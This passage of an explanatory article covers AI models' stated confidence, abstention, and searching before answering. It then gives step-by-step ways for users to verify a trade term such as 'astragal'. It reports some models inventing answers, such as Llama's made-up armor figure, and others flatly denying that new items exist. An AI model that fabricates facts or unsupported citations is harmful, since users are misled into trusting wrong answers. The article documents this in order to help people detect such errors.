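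The number is only useful if it is accurate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's internal confidence, after adjustment on questions with known answers, strongly predicted whether it was right. It also predicted when the model abstained. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. But users see the confidence a model states in words or numbers, which tends to be too high. Stated confidence may also be only weakly related to whether a model answers. The models Moon tested answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the required level than when it was below.

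Software can instead compute a confidence score from the model's internal probabilities and withhold answers that score below a limit. Moon adjusted such a score on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, where it did worse at the 75% requirement than adding the "I abstain" line. A score adjusted on general trivia may therefore mislead on the names of door parts. OpenAI's preference for words over percentages seems sensible until the numbers are more reliable.

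### Searching before answering

The Model Spec says that an assistant asked for Paraguay's population should search instead of giving a census figure from memory, which is probably out of date. Searching can also help a model recognize questions it can't answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with the video game Minecraft, which keeps gaining new items. The study gave 27 models access to the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, then asked 700 questions answerable from those pages and 300 about later additions to the game.

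One question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives a horse. The answer is 4, but the wiki did not document the item until July 2025. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that its pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Llama 3.3 70B, without a search, made up the figure 8. Qwen3 32B answered 0, on the grounds that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game".

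The reply from Qwen3 shows that an assistant can be too quick to say that something doesn't exist. An item missing from old pages may be new. When asked about an unfamiliar term such as "leaf batten", an assistant is safer saying "I can't find this term in door catalogs, so it may be new, local or a mistake" than making up a meaning or flatly denying that the term exists.

A single search made models more likely to report that they lacked the answer in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. But with the option of up to two more rounds of searching, they became less likely to report this in 30 of the 40. Accuracy on the answerable questions barely rose, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Related pages that lack the needed fact may lead a model to give an answer anyway.

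When models answered without a search, turning on reasoning made 8 of 13 less likely to admit they didn't know and none more likely. Many of them instead denied that the item they were asked about existed. Thakur and colleagues counted these denials as failures, and the finding changes if denials count as abstentions.

### Marking what comes from memory

When an assistant searches the web, it often mixes what it finds with what it learned in training. It could say which is which, for example by writing "The manufacturer's page calls this an astragal. From memory, joiners in Scotland use the word for a window bar." The user would then know that the page can confirm only the first statement.

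The model draws on retrieved pages and its training at the same time and keeps no record of which one a statement came from. It might therefore label a statement as sourced when the page doesn't support it, much as assistants already link to pages that don't support their statements. Software could catch some of these errors by comparing each sentence with the page. Nobody seems to have tested whether labels showing where a statement came from help users find errors. In an earlier experiment, colored highlights for well-supported and doubtful statements lowered trust overall.

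### What users can do themselves

Asking a neutral question takes no extra effort and avoids giving the assistant a mistaken belief to agree with. "What is this strip called?" is neutral, while "Where can I buy a mullion for this gap?" assumes that the strip is a mullion. Tests with false statements show that the wording can change the answer. A user hesitating between two terms can add "or is it something else?", since both may be wrong.

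A user can ask again in a new conversation, where nothing said earlier can influence the answer. A different answer is a useful warning, but getting the same one is only weak evidence that it is right. In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Of the 10 errors, 5 are guesses, which it repeats only 20% of the time, and 5 are errors it learned from false text, which it repeats 95% of the time, as often as it repeats right answers. If the user asks every question again, the two answers agree on about 91 questions, and 6% of those answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the original 100. On the other 9 or so questions, about half of the original answers are wrong.

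Nearly all the errors that remain after asking an assistant the same question several times are ones it learned from its training text, and asking again would remove few of them. For example, some assistants repeat the mistaken phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" because it is in their training text, and they could do so every time they are asked. Asking another company's assistant is only a slightly better check, because its training text probably includes many of the same web pages.

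A source is better evidence, but only if the user opens it. The assistant should have search switched on, because a model that cites from memory may invent the reference. The user can then search the page for the term and see whether it means the same thing there as in the assistant's answer. They should also check who wrote the page, when, and for which country.

The most direct way to check a term is to look it up in a reference work whose editors didn't rely on the assistant. General dictionaries cover ordinary words. Standards define many technical terms, and term banks, such as the European Union's IATE and the Canadian government's TERMIUM Plus, label their entries by subject field. A dictionary published before 2022 can't contain an error copied from ChatGPT, but a recent web page could. A rare term may be missing from all of these, so a manufacturer's catalog or a trade association's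 glossary is sometimes the best source.

### Checking the name of the door strip

The person writing the warehouse report first has to decide whether to check the term. A thorough check might take three minutes, and a wrong term could waste an hour of someone's time, so checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5%. The chance may well be that high for an unfamiliar trade term.

They start by describing the strip without suggesting a name, and they give the country and what the strip is attached to: "What is the correct term, in American commercial buildings, for a vertical metal strip fixed to the edge of one of a pair of doors, covering the gap when they close?" The assistant answers "astragal".

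A user who described a door part and was told it is called an "astragal" can check the term by asking, in a new conversation, what "astragal" means in door hardware. The user leaves out the description so that the assistant can't repeat it. If the assistant describes a strip on a pair of doors, the two answers are consistent. That makes a random guess less likely, but both answers come from the same model and could share an error.

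They then look the word up. A dictionary confirms that it exists but may describe only a rounded molding, which would not settle the question. A door manufacturer's catalog is more useful because it pictures astragals attached to the edge of one door. The catalog also shows mullions, and the inspector can tell the two apart by opening both doors, because an astragal moves with its door while a mullion stays in the middle of the opening.

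If the assistant had answered "leaf batten", the second conversation might have produced a convincing definition of it. But the dictionary and the catalog would not have listed the term, so the inspector could have left it out and described the part instead.

The description is worth keeping even after the term is confirmed. The report could say "the astragal (the metal strip covering the gap between the two doors) is loose", so that a supplier who uses another name for the part still knows what to send.
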